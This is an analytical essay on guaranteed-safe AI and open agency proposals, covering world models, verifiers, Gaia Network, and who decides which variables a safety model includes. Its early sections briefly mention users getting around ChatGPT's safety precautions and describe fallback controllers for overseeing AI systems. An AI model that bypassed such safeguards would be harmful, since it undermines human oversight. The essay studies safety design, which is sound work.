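# Who Builds the World Model? Stakeholders and Modelling Choices in Open Agency and Guaranteed-Safe AI Proposals

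## World models, safety specifications and the people who supply them

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for showing that an AI system is safe by calculating its effects from an explicit mathematical model of its surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family. David Dalrymple, who publishes as davidad, sketched a related proposal, the Open Agency Architecture, in 2022. Safeguarded AI, a research programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), funds work on some parts of these proposals.

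The case for calculation starts from the limits of testing. Tests can reveal faults, but passing them is little evidence about situations nobody tried. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated over several months, only for users to get around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A guarantee would have to cover untried situations too, so someone has to describe how the world responds to the system's actions, and the guarantee holds only relative to that description. Supporters of these proposals want the people a system affects to have a say in what counts as safe, but they have written much less about how much say those people should have over the description of the world.

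### The three components

*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), Kolly and Segerie's exposition of Davidad's architecture, includes his example about hearing. You don't need a deep understanding of music to be confident that your hearing is safe, as long as the sound pressure stays below 80 decibels. Suppose an AI system sets the volume of the loudspeakers in a hall. Its policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation, which here means how far it turns the volume up or down given what the microphones have picked up so far.

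The world model gives the sound pressure that will follow at every seat for each state of the hall and each volume setting. The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, for instance that the probability of any seat exceeding 80 decibels stays below some small number. The verifier determines whether the policy meets the specification in the model. In the strongest versions, it also produces a proof certificate that a much simpler program can check.

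The model does not have to give a single prediction. For example, an audience absorbs sound, but the organisers may have no good basis for assigning probabilities to different attendance figures. This is called Knightian uncertainty, whereas Bayesian uncertainty can be expressed as a probability. To represent both, the model may return a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions used together when no single one can be justified. The verifier then has to establish its bound for every distribution in the set.

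Dalrymple and colleagues give a formal version in an appendix. They write S for the set of world states, A for the set of actions and O for the set of observations. A policy π turns the history of observations and actions into a probability distribution over the next action. A world model is a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

which takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m). A system qualifies as guaranteed safe if the answer lies in some permissible set.

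The appendix takes S as given. In the hall, S might record the sound pressure at each seat and nothing beyond the walls. People asleep next door then appear in no state, so no specification in these terms can mention them, and the verifier will certify a policy that wakes them. A specification that seems to cover everyone can have the same gap. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of the ARIA programme, gives a sample specification requiring that the probability that someone comes to harm under the AI controller, and would not have come to harm had it done nothing, stay below one in ten thousand. Formally, "someone" is a variable v ranging over a set V, and modellers can define "harmed" in the same language as the rest of the model. Whoever chooses the members of V and defines "harmed" therefore decides much of what the guarantee covers.

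The framework does address a different weakness, inaccuracy. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification over n steps in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this lower bound is about 37% over a thousand steps. But ε measures only errors in what the model includes, so it would be zero for a model that predicts the sound at every seat perfectly but leaves out the neighbours.

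### What the 2024 definition requires

Definition 3.1 in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that a world model, a safety specification and a verifier produce between them. (Each may also be a set or a distribution: several world models, say, in place of one.) It sets three criteria:

1. The specification expresses society's risk criteria, and collective deliberation should "ideally" settle what those are.
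2. The verifier supplies a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof certificate or a bound on a probability, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.
3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of allowing for too much.

The definition includes a process for setting the risk criteria, though it qualifies this with "ideally". It also sets a standard for what the world model should cover, but does not mention how the model should be built or by whom.

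The rest of the paper softens this but does not reverse it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from Level 0, where there is no model, to Level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and no model is necessary. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. Level 3 consists of causal models, perhaps generated with the help of machine learning, that human domain experts have fully audited. It is the only level for which they specify who does the checking. In the worked examples, domain experts encode parts of the model for a self-driving car, and stakeholders help craft the specification for rewriting old software.

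The discussion section comes closest to giving the public a role in the model. The paper argues that developers in other safety-critical industries have to state every assumption behind a safety claim, that the regulator "and society at large" can challenge assumptions they find unacceptable, and that guaranteed-safe AI would allow the same. Since the paper also describes world models as a way of making the designers' assumptions explicit, regulators and the public could presumably challenge the model too. They would do so after the modellers have done their work, though, and the paper does not say what a successful challenge would change.

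On a more generous reading, deliberation over risk criteria indirectly influences which variables the model includes. The model must describe the world finely enough to express the specifications that people care about, so if the public deliberates first and decides that sleep next door matters, the modellers must represent what happens next door. This depends on deliberation coming before modelling. If the participants receive a finished model and state their criteria in its terms, the model limits which criteria they can state. The third criterion does not correct this, because it measures coverage by relevance to the specification they were able to write.

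### Modelling, planning and acting

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (davidad, 2022) divides the work into stages, which makes its order easier to see. First, people and AI services learn a world model from scientific data and elicit human stakeholders' preferences. A planner then searches for a policy that satisfies those preferences well in the model. Nothing acts in real time until after this search. Kolly and Segerie compare the sequence to a newcomer to chess who works out the rules, devises a strategy, examines it and then plays.

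Davidad's precedent is MuZero, a game-playing program that also plans against a world model, although its designers did not train that model to be readable by people. The architecture would need a readable model. That might be attainable because, as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes, the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. People who could never follow a superhuman planner's reasoning might still be able to read the rules it plans against and object to them.

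The plan rests partly on the bet that the world's rules come close to being as compact as those of chess. Davidad calls this the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis, which holds that it is feasible to train a "purely descriptive/predictive" model that captures enough of the critical dynamics and that a group of humans fully understands, in the way people understand existing science. Another bet, the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis, concerns the wishes. It holds that the model's trajectories (sequences of states and actions) have some human-understandable features such that keeping them all near zero makes a catastrophe for humanity very unlikely. Davidad does not claim that these features would capture everything people value, and he thinks the present stage does not require them to.

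People contribute different things to the two halves of the first stage. AI services that davidad calls modellers would write most of the world model, and humans would review their edits in a version-control system. Other AI services, the elicitors, would help stakeholders express their wishes in the formal language of that model. In this description, the language exists before stakeholders express their wishes in it. But in an answer that Kolly and Segerie print in an annex, davidad says that the architecture would elicit "independent goal specifications and even differing world-models from multiple stakeholders". That goes beyond Definition 3.1 and would address much of the worry about the neighbours. However, no component in the 2022 post is explicitly meant to collect such models.

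### What "multi-scale" means

One level of detail can be enough to model the acoustics of a hall. A model for more general use needs several, so the proposals call for multi-scale models, which describe the same things at different levels and link the levels. Kolly and Segerie explain this with a robot conducting a chemistry experiment in a room. The model has to take the laws of chemistry into account, or the verifier could not rule out an explosion. Without the experiment, the model generally doesn't need to simulate the microscopic level, and simulating an entire room from its molecules up is computationally infeasible anyway. The model must therefore be able to represent molecules in one corner of the room and only larger objects, such as robots and tables, in the rest.

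An abstraction map is the function that takes a detailed state to the coarser state that the model records. It might turn an arrangement of molecules in a flask into a temperature and a pressure. Many arrangements then become one state, which simplifies the model but can remove differences that matter for safety. If two flasks have the same temperature and pressure but one contains a contaminant that will make it explode, a map that keeps only temperature and pressure assigns both the same state. Dalrymple and colleagues reserve Level 4 for models that are provably sound abstractions of physical law. Roughly, an abstraction is sound when anything that can happen in the detailed description also appears as a possibility in the coarse one. Soundness protects predictions about whatever the coarse level contains, but it doesn't determine what that level should contain.

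A comment under davidad's post illustrates why that matters with a toy version of part of the plan, in which a policy puts two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate. People build a model that runs from quantum chemistry up to strawberries and plates, and someone then proves that the policy completes the task "and has no other high-level effect". The proof covers only the high-level effects that the builders included in the model. For the full-sized version, Kolly and Segerie think that quantum chemistry is deep enough, but say it remains unclear how much of the biosphere and human civilisation the model would need to include.

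Models at different scales also use different mathematics, such as differential equations or Markov chains (systems that jump at random from state to state). This is why there is interest in a meta-ontology. An ontology is the set of objects, variables and relations that a particular model contains, and a meta-ontology is the general formal language for writing ontologies. Dalrymple's thesis focuses on the meta-ontology. He takes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton the view that the outside world is endlessly complex and that designers should not build their own picture of it into a system. He leaves the particular ontologies to AI assistants supervised by human domain experts.

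### From the 2022 post to the 2026 thesis

Davidad published his post in December 2022 and labelled it an early draft. The name "open agency" came from Eric Drexler, whose own account, *The Open Agency Model* (February 2023), describes roles and relationships but leaves open which systems fill the roles. Kolly and Segerie's exposition, which davidad proofread, followed in April 2023. *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an open agency*, by Turan, Collins and colleagues (May 2023), outlines a small version for decisions such as funding allocation and participatory budgeting. Its simplest "world model" is a council of experts who write down what they think is likely to happen under a given policy.

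ARIA's programme thesis came out in February 2024. The next month davidad added a note to his old post, saying that the thesis had largely superseded it and that he no longer used "OAA" as a proper noun, although he still considered Safeguarded AI an open agency architecture. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* appeared in May 2024. In May 2026 Ammann, as the programme's director, set out a revised thesis in *Safeguarded AI* (version 2.0).

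The proposed scope of the world model has narrowed over time. The 2022 post called for modelling enough of the world's critical dynamics to end the period of acute risk from AI. The 2024 thesis aimed for a demonstration in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid or optimising clinical trials. The 2026 thesis, written after a change of course, starts with cybersecurity, in the hope of moving on to physical systems as the tools improve.

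Parts of this architecture exist, but the whole is still a proposal. Engineers have long written world models by hand for aircraft controllers and other settings where they know or control the environment. Ammann cites the seL4 microkernel, a formally verified operating-system core that withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. About two years after the original post, one of the exposition's two authors reviewed its progress and did not recommend such agendas to policymakers, mainly because there were no prototypes, not even a toy version built on the video game *Super Mario*. The reviewer also knew of nothing public from the AI Objectives Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 roadmap. That review predates most of the programme's work, but the 2026 thesis still lists determining the meta-ontology as an aim. ARIA has fully funded the work on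 tools, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

The public's role in the 2026 thesis is similar to its role in the 2024 definition. Ammann wants diverse groups of stakeholders to deliberate "over acceptable risks and safety specifications", and she lists creating processes for this among the open challenges. Elsewhere she says that software should help stakeholders articulate assumptions, among other things, which could give them a say in the world model if someone builds it that way.

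Three questions therefore remain open: who writes and who approves the model, who chooses its variables, and whether stakeholders can influence those choices. The model could be written or approved by an engineer, a domain expert, or an AI service whose output somebody reviews. Whoever chooses the variables decides whether the model of the hall includes anything outside its walls. The neighbours might get a vote only on the noise limit at the seats already in the model, or they might be able to have their bedrooms added to it.

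## Who writes and approves the world model

Suppose a tenant who lives next door to the concert hall wants the hall's world model to include her flat. Someone or something has to write the new lines, and other people may get to review and reject them. Four proposals divide these jobs differently.

In the Open Agency Architecture, AI services write the world model and people review it. The AI Objectives Institute's roadmap starts with a council of experts. Dalrymple and colleagues, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also discuss machine-learned models, which have no author in the usual sense. In the Gaia Network, which Roman Leventov and Rafael Kaufmann proposed in December 2023, anyone can publish a model of their own part of the world, and users choose the models that predict best for them.

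| Proposal | Who writes | Who reviews | Who can reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Agency Architecture | AI modellers, using data and human ideas | Human stakeholders | No rule given |
| AI Objectives Institute roadmap | A council of experts, later with language models | The same experts | No rule given |
| Learned models | A training process that developers set up | Testers, or domain experts at Level 3 | No rule given, though regulators and the public could challenge assumptions |
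| Gaia Network | Anyone who publishes a model | Anyone who might use it | Each user, for their own purposes only |

### One edit in the Open Agency Architecture

Davidad's 2022 post lists the parts of the process without following a change through them. The tenant's request would probably go something like this.

The wall first has to get on the agenda. In Kolly and Segerie's account, a recommendation system selects which physical phenomenon the modellers should add next. Davidad's agenda-setting system instead helps the stakeholders' representatives agree on which outcomes are up for negotiation. In both accounts, people can suggest ideas to the modellers, so the tenant could propose modelling the wall.

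A modeller then writes a draft. The modeller might use building records and sound measurements to propose that the wall reduces the noise by between 30 and 50 decibels, with the range covering what nobody has measured. Davidad wants some modellers to look for problems in the current model by generating sequences of events that it allows but that people would find very surprising. If the draft had a plus or minus sign wrong, one of them might generate an evening when the flat is louder than the hall. A reviewer could see that this was wrong without reading any equations.

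Next, people review the draft. Davidad hopes they will only need to give feedback in ordinary language and do something like code review, in which programmers read each other's changes before adding them to a shared program. Kolly and Segerie expect more of the reviewers, who would verify the model line by line. A version-control system records which stakeholders have reviewed each piece, who defers to whom and where people have agreed to disagree. Kolly and Segerie compare it to Git, which most programmers use to track changes, and to Wikipedia's review mechanisms. In this case the record might show that an acoustician approved the edit, the tenant deferred to the acoustician, and the hall's owner disapproved because he thinks the wall is thicker.

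Davidad's post describes what the system should record at this point but gives no rule for accepting an edit. If every reviewer has to approve, the owner can keep the flat out of the model indefinitely. Under majority rule, people who know nothing about walls can outvote the acoustician. Many software projects have a maintainer who decides, but then much depends on who appoints the maintainer. The phrase "agree to disagree" suggests that an edit might go in with the objection attached, and a credal set could include both the owner's figure and the acoustician's. That would help if they disagree about the wall, but not if the owner thinks the flat shouldn't be in the model at all.

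Stakeholders state their wishes in the language of the model, so when an edit to the model is accepted, a second version-control system has to update the older wishes to match. Programmers call this rebasing. The tenant could not enter a wish about the noise in her bedroom until the edit was accepted.

All this reviewing is expensive, and one question under the post is whether people could learn to trust AI systems without having to vet every change to the world model. Davidad replied that he would prefer this, but feared that such methods would not be ready before someone built artificial general intelligence. He wants whatever the AI systems learn (L) to affect the world (W) on a large scale only by way of human understanding (H):

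L → H → W

He accepts that L is larger than H, and would throw away the parts that don't fit, presumably at some cost in accuracy.

The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis concerns a group, so H does not stand for one person's understanding, and no member would need to understand the whole model. Each reviewer would know some parts well and defer on the rest. The record of who deferred to whom is one of the more useful features of the design because it shows how many people checked an edit themselves. If 900 stakeholders approve the edit about the wall but 899 are deferring to the acoustician, only the acoustician has checked it.

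### Whether people can review a formal model

Another objection under the post was that people are bad at evaluating formal statements, even ones only a few hundred lines long. The objection was about specifications, but a world model would be written in the same kind of language and be far longer. Davidad gave three reasons for hope. The best formal descriptions might be surprisingly short, because the world may have natural concepts that any good description would use. Code review already works on a very large scale. By his account, at least three people have reviewed each of the several billion lines in Google's codebase, which is highly reliable. AI assistants could also help, although he warned that reading a language model's output can't replace understanding the formal text, because the output is often untrue.

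Google's example is good evidence that many specialists can divide up the reading of a huge formal text. But its reviewers are programmers hired for their ability to read code, so we can infer little from them about whether the tenant could take part. Running the program also reveals many faults that reviewers miss. Modellers can similarly compare a world model's predictions with existing data, but such tests have the same limits that these proposals are meant to overcome.

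Line-by-line review is also much better at finding wrong lines than missing ones. The tenant would only notice that her flat was missing if someone showed her the model and she knew what to look for.

Kolly and Segerie think the world model's complexity almost rules out Python, a popular and fairly readable programming language. They expect the model to need a new language, perhaps one that uses category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics about how structures relate to one another. They worry that even domain experts would have trouble checking the result. Davidad's plan also draws on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning under Knightian uncertainty. Kolly and Segerie report a claim by Vanessa, presumably the researcher Vanessa Kosoy, that only three people in the world fully understand the series of articles that sets out the theory.

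This 2023 figure probably overstates the problem. In a footnote, davidad explains that by "infra-Bayesian" he mostly means credal sets, which are a small part of the theory. A reviewer can disagree with "between 30 and 50 decibels" without knowing the theorems that let the verifier use the range. Someone has to check those theorems, but only once, not for every edit. Kolly and Segerie also mention AlgebraicJulia, a software project meant to make category theory usable by non-mathematicians.

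Lay reviewers would do best on matters they know first-hand. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They suggest that the world model instead include a set of things each person might do, and that the verifier check the policy against all of them. The tenant is well placed to review this set. If it has her asleep only between eleven and seven, but she sometimes works nights and sleeps in the afternoon, she will notice the mistake before an acoustician does.

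For most of the model, though, the tenant would need a translation. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest favouring theories that software can convert into ordinary language and back with very little error. This would catch a summary that drops half the content, but not every misunderstanding. Suppose the formal text defines "occupants" as the people in the hall, the English version reads "the policy protects all occupants", and converting it back restores the original definition. No content has been lost, but the tenant may still think that "occupants" includes her.

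Lay people could plausibly review particular claims about their own lives, presented in plain language or as examples of what the model allows. It is much less plausible that they could review the whole formal text. Davidad's reasons for hope are arguments by analogy, and he doesn't offer a trial with reviewers.

### The later vote on deployment

In the Open Agency Architecture, stakeholders vote later in the process, on the policy rather than the world model. After the planner finds several policies, a "bargaining solver" works out how good each one would be for each stakeholder. It selects one that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Stakeholders then receive reports on what the policy would do and on where the world is heading without it, and decide together whether the policy is ready to deploy. Davidad suggests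 a weighted majority vote, or any other procedure that a weighted majority prefers.

Approving the model and approving the policy are separate decisions. The hall's owner might accept everything the model predicts about the wall and still vote against a policy that keeps the music quiet. If the model leaves out the tenant, the reports would contain nothing about her sleep, since they would presumably come from the model. She could still vote against the policy on general suspicion, but she would need enough other votes to block it, and blocking it wouldn't oblige anyone to change the model.

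Kolly and Segerie ask whether the stakeholders would be countries, religions, companies or even future people, and how to represent and weight them. They raise these questions about the bargaining, but the same questions apply equally to reviewing edits.

The tenant might get another chance when the policy expires. Kolly and Segerie explain that people could delete the top-level policy and repeat the earlier stages, which include modelling. It is unclear how long she would have to wait. They give a week as an example time limit for this policy, whereas davidad's post suggests that the founding coalition might set it at some number of decades.

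### A council of experts

The AI Objectives Institute's roadmap avoids many of these difficulties by starting in plain language. The council that Turan and colleagues propose would write forecasts in prose, after consulting simulations or other tools where they exist. For example, an acoustician might write that the people next door will hear the bass until midnight if the music is played at full volume. The tenant can read that and, if she disagrees, explain why.

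The drawback is that a verifier can't calculate anything from prose. A council would also be too slow for a planner that may need to compare thousands of policies, because the council would have to consider each one.

Turan and colleagues therefore plan to turn the forecasts into numbers and eventually into formal models. The experts might move sliders, or choose sides in a series of bets while the software narrows down the odds. A language model could translate their answers into the parameters of a ready-made template, then use their feedback to propose more detailed templates that fill the gaps in their models. Later, a language model might write a whole formal model from a short description. To train it, Turan and colleagues would have a language model summarise each formal model in a collection in English, then train the language model to produce each formal model from its summary.

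At each step the software does more of the writing, and even a conversion that looks technical can change what the model can express. The experts' estimates would be continuous, for example a curve showing how likely each sound level is. One of the modelling languages in the roadmap allows only a finite number of states, so software would have to cut the curve into bands. If one band runs from 75 to 85 decibels, the model no longer shows whether a level in that band is above or below the 80-decibel limit. Davidad and three colleagues spent a few days on software that learns where to make such cuts, and the roadmap describes the early results as promising in simple cases. An acoustician who approved the curve would also need to see the bands before her approval could cover them.

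In the roadmap, only experts and language models take part in building the world model. The public comes in afterwards, when participants say which features of a decision they care about. The comments under davidad's post describe a similar division of labour for very simple worlds, in which forecasters work out which outcomes follow from which actions and a broader group of stakeholders decides what the outcomes are worth.

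This is sensible for many questions, because the acoustician knows more about walls. But the tenant knows facts relevant to the forecast, such as when she sleeps and which sounds get through. A council would learn these only if it asked her or counted her as an expert on her own flat.

### Models that come out of training

Dalrymple and colleagues think that writing a model by hand gives the best understanding of its assumptions, but they doubt that people could write a sufficiently accurate one for an AI system that deals directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. In such cases, machine learning or some other automatic process would have to produce the model. This is awkward for stakeholders, because systems that affect more people are less likely to have a model written by a person.

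One method is to have language models write probabilistic programs, which describe how chance and cause produce events. People who can program can read these. Another is Bayesian induction, which spreads belief over many theories at once. If T is a theory and D is the data, then

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × P(T)

A theory's weight therefore depends on the weight it had before the data were seen and on how probable it made the data. Computing these weights exactly is rarely feasible, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate them and to produce theories in proportion to their weight. They refer readers to Bengio for a fuller account. *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) describes Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" as a system that acts cautiously within the uncertainty of its world models, and adds that it may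 need massive computing power.

People decide what data to collect, what language the theories may use and how much weight each theory starts with. They therefore take on much of the author's role, although no committee decides which theory wins. If nobody puts a microphone in the tenant's flat, for example, the data may not distinguish a theory that is right about her bedroom from one that is wrong about it. No theory will mention the flat if the language cannot describe it.

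People can still examine the result. At Level 2 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, the model is machine-learned, and testers check whether it gives enough credence to specific human-made models, such as those in the scientific literature. An acoustician could check how much credence it gives a textbook formula for sound passing through a wall, but the tenant has no formula to compare it with. At Level 3, domain experts audit the whole model, which may have been produced by the same method as a Level 2 model. Dalrymple and colleagues think that programs written by language models could end up at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending partly on how much auditing people do. Developers who want to save money can therefore skip the audit and still have a working model.

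Continued learning also complicates auditing. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that training can continue while the system is running, which should make its estimates more accurate. But an audit covers the model only as it stood at the time, so someone has to decide which later changes are large enough to need another audit. Dalrymple and colleagues want the relevant parts of the model to be open to auditing or monitoring while the system runs, which would at least let people notice the changes.

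### The Gaia Network

Leventov and Kaufmann's proposal allows several models of the same thing to exist side by side, without shared approval. They compare the network to the Web, where anyone can put up a page, and contrast it with Wikipedia, where editors must agree on one version of each article.

Each model belongs to a node, which Leventov and Kaufmann call a Gaia agent. A node has a context, a machine-readable description of what its model is about, which could be one particular field or all farms. The context also specifies which sensors supply the model, which equipment its outputs control, and how these connect to the model's variables, which form the node's local ontology. Nodes publish, query and update models through a set of operations called the Gaia protocol. The protocol requires little of a model beyond a context and some form of approximate Bayesian inference, so that other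 nodes can read the model's contents as claims about the world.

A follow-up primer, *Gaia Network*, gives the example of a plant geneticist with a new strain of maize. She has two years of harvest data from four fields, and her model explains yield in terms of strain, soil and rainfall. She links some of its parameters, such as the expected improvement from gene editing, to entries in the Gaia Ontology, a shared list of definitions. The network supplies a pooled estimate from every other study that uses the same entry, which she takes as her starting point. When she publishes, her revised estimate joins the pool, but her data stay private.

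Each node decides how much weight to give each study, so there need not be one official pool. A user can reject a model by giving it almost no weight, but can't reject it for anyone else. The Ontology brings back some central control, because whoever maintains its definitions would have some of the power that Gaia is supposed to do without. The geneticist can put any variable she likes in her own model, but she can pool it with other people's only under a shared definition.

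To compare contributions, the nodes need a common unit, and the proposal uses free energy. Roughly, this measures how badly a model's beliefs fit the information available. Walters and colleagues write x for the hidden state of the world, o for what the node observes, p for the model and q for the node's current beliefs about x. The free energy is

F(q) = E_q[ln q(x) − ln p(x, o)]

and it obeys

ln p(o) = D_KL(q(x) ‖ p(x | o)) − F(q)

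The term D_KL measures how far the node's beliefs are from the ones it ought to have, given the model and the observation. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two match. In that case F is −ln p(o), so the model that gave the observation the higher probability has the lower free energy. Suppose one model gave a farmer's actual harvest a probability of 0.2 and another gave it 0.05. Their free energies are about 1.61 and 3.00, a difference of 1.39 in favour of the first model. When a node takes in a contribution, it credits the contributor with the resulting fall in its own free energy.

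Kaufmann's company, Digital Gaia, built a prototype called Fangorn in the first half of 2023. Each node represented one piece of farmland. The company worked with several organisations, including Savimbo, which manages community-led farming and conservation projects in Colombia. ChatGPT wrote much of the world model, turning material from experts, scientific literature and field reports into a probabilistic program. The program then used satellite images and data supplied by the projects to assess how well each project had done, for investors, donors and buyers of carbon credits.

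Readers of the proposal had trouble seeing what the network would add. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote that he had tried to read everything it linked to and still couldn't think of one example. He asked for a concrete story in which someone building a particular AI tool runs into a particular cost that Gaia reduces. Kaufmann replied that, in his company's experience, farmers and conservation projects need to prove their results to donors and carbon credit buyers. Existing systems are closed, so outsiders can't check why one assumed that a field had captured a certain amount of carbon. Leventov imagined the maker of a nutrition app who wants to sell anonymous data to hedge funds and has to negotiate with each of them separately.

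Kaufmann's answer describes a real need for models that outsiders can inspect. He reported that the pilot worked so well that users kept asking for a finished product, although that is the company's own account. He also disclosed that the pilot did not fully implement the free-energy economics or the models of whom to trust, which are the parts that would be used to choose between competing models. Leventov conceded that a network with few models would offer little or no advantage to anyone who joined, and thought it more promising for start-ups to build separate applications first and agree on a protocol later.

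In their 2025 paper, Walters and colleagues, including Kaufmann, examined the use of free energy for safety. They simulated motorway traffic in which some self-driving cars had a gatekeeper, a program that estimates the risk ahead and can override the car's policy. Every five steps, the gatekeeper played out 128 possible futures, each ten steps long. After 1,200 simulations of each set-up, they concluded that gatekeepers made the traffic as a whole safer, even when few cars had one.

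The experiment tested gatekeepers rather than a network of competing models. Walters and colleagues present it as an advantage that stakeholders "need only specify their preferences over system outcomes", which leaves the model to someone else. In the simulation, the researchers set even the preferences, choosing the target speed and the collision penalty by rule of thumb.

### What a reward for accuracy encourages

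Gaia lets the tenant publish a model of her flat without anyone's permission, but whether anyone would use it depends on what the network rewards.

If the hall's node has microphones only inside the hall, the noise in the tenant's bedroom has no effect on what they pick up. Adding that noise to the model as a variable, as she proposes, leaves p(o) in the free energy formula unchanged, so the lowest free energy the node can reach is also unchanged. She gets no credit for the variable, however much she minds the noise. If the node can only estimate the variable roughly, its free energy goes up, and on this measure the model has got worse.

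She could put a microphone in her bedroom and publish the readings. Her own node would then do better with the new variable. But the node that receives a contribution calculates the credit for it, and the hall's node gains nothing from her readings unless there is some reason for it to predict them.

The *Gaia Network* primer considers both a study's epistemic impact (how much uncertainty it removes) and its pragmatic impact (how much it improves decisions). Most of the demand for models is supposed to come from decision engines, such as farm-management software, and this demand would lead people to build more and better models where decision-makers need them. Gaia would therefore reward modelling what people care about, provided those people make the decisions.

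In the primer's example, a farm manager uses software that predicts the next harvest, the risk of crop failure, soil health and the spread of herbicide resistance. People who live downstream might prefer a forecast of how much herbicide will reach the river. They could publish one, but the manager would not need to consult it unless the river affects her too.

Leventov and Kaufmann argue that the network would converge on the truth, because good models gain influence with each new observation and users learn to ignore bad ones. They call this argument heuristic and point out an exception. Further evidence can't correct a model that gives some possibility a probability of zero, and they say modellers routinely make this mistake by choosing too simple a structure. A farm's model that omits the river has this problem, and it might never change even if other nodes model the river correctly.

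For AI safety, the primer proposes that decision engines judge an AI system's actions by the preferences and safety constraints of everyone who uses the network. This would leave out the preferences and constraints of people downstream who have never joined. Leventov and Kaufmann may offer the most promising remedy. They compare some decision engines to regulators, which can order a bank to change how it models risk. A regulator could likewise order the farm to consult the river model, or the hall to consult the tenant's model. The people affected could then write their own model, but they would depend on an authority outside the network to make anyone use it.

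## How the model's variables are chosen, and what leaving one out does

A fishing village lies downstream of a reservoir. The water company that owns the reservoir wants an AI system to decide how much water to release each day, and the system's world model predicts flood damage, the reliability of the supply and the company's costs. The villagers want the model to include the flow of their river too. Even if the company lets them propose edits, they depend on choices made by the designers of the modelling language, the modellers and experts who describe the reservoir, and whoever decides what to model next.

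### The language, the domain and the order of work

The language designers choose the meta-ontology, the language in which modellers write all the particular models. Kolly and Segerie list seven kinds of mathematics that davidad wants it to unite. They include stochastic differential equations, which suit quantities that vary continuously under random influences, and Markov chains that jump at fixed intervals. He wants modellers to be able to treat time, space and state each as continuous or discrete, in any combination. A model of the reservoir could need both, because a river's flow is continuous and a sluice gate may be either open or shut. Ammann also argues against settling on any one existing language, because that would limit the possible applications too early.

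A broad language lets modellers include the river but gives them no reason to. In an online exchange, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Davidad suggests it might be good to build the concept of a boundary into the meta-ontology. The resulting models would then be more likely to contain moral patients, beings whose interests matter morally. A language with boundaries built in might prompt the reservoir's modellers to include the villagers, though not necessarily their river. In his main plan, which is more neutral, the language would describe causes and effects, people would help create the ontology of each domain, and finding the boundaries in it could be a later layer of interpretation.

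The modellers and domain experts choose this ontology, and they have good technical reasons to keep it small. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract set of states can make a policy easier to verify and some specifications easier to express, although the predictions may become less accurate. If the company has asked only about floods and supply, modelling the flow below the dam adds equations without improving either prediction much.

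Expert review is unlikely to catch the omission, because reviewers find wrong lines more easily than missing ones. Davidad also wants modellers to make changes small enough for one expert in the relevant field to fully understand. As a result, nobody asks a hydrologist checking one equation whether the whole model leaves out a village.

The agenda-setting system determines the order of the work, which matters if the modellers don't get to everything. Kolly and Segerie describe a job that involves going through two million scientific papers, only a handful of which contain crucial information, and the roadmap they include calls for an international consortium by 2029. With that workload and schedule, a phenomenon low on the list may still be unmodelled when the policy goes into use.

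Much therefore depends on how the system ranks phenomena, which neither davidad nor Kolly and Segerie specify. The village's river will rank near the bottom if the system favours whatever most improves the existing predictions, and it will also rank low if the system counts requests, because the village is small. The designers could reserve some of the modellers' time for requests from affected people, however few, but neither account includes such a rule.

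### Time horizon, spatial boundary and baseline

Even if a model includes the river, the verifier can miss the harm, for example because it occurs after the time horizon, which is how far ahead the verifier checks. Short horizons make verification easier, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a supporter of the approach, describes an even shorter check. An advanced controller runs the system, and a more cautious one takes over if the system is about to reach a state from which it could not recover. The verifier may then need to look only two steps ahead.

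Checking a policy over a short period suits dangers that arrive quickly, such as water rising towards the top of the dam, but it serves the villagers less well. Suppose they want the river to run dry on no more than ten days a year, and the verifier checks one week at a time. A week has only seven days, so a policy could pass every check and still dry the river all summer. The modellers could fix this by adding a running total of dry days to the state, but somebody would have to request that variable. A yearly total would still miss a fall in the catch three years later caused by fish failing to spawn.

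The spatial boundary can cause a similar problem. Kolly and Segerie want to confine each narrow AI agent to one part of its environment and train it in a simulator that covers a small part of the world model in more detail. This sensibly limits where the agent acts, but its actions can have effects outside that area. If the simulator for the sluice gates ends at the dam, it leaves out what the released water does downstream.

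The modellers also need a baseline, because a specification that limits harm has to say what people are worse off than. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition of harm in an appendix. Roughly, an event harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The outcome it causes has a lower utility than a default.
2. Some alternative event would have caused an outcome with a higher utility.

The default depends on the context and comes "as part of the model". Ammann keeps the baseline from Dalrymple's sample specification, which is what would happen if the system did nothing. Under a similar rule in Davidad's 2022 post, only the effects of the AI system's own actions would count while it is building infrastructure across the planet.

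"Doing nothing" could mean several things for a reservoir. Suppose the river runs dry on 50 days a year under the company's present routine, never ran dry before the dam, and would be dry all year if the gates stayed shut. A policy that dries it for 60 days a year is 10 days worse than the present routine, 60 days worse than having no dam and 305 days better than leaving the gates shut. The villagers could agree with every prediction in the model and still lose the argument because of the choice of baseline.

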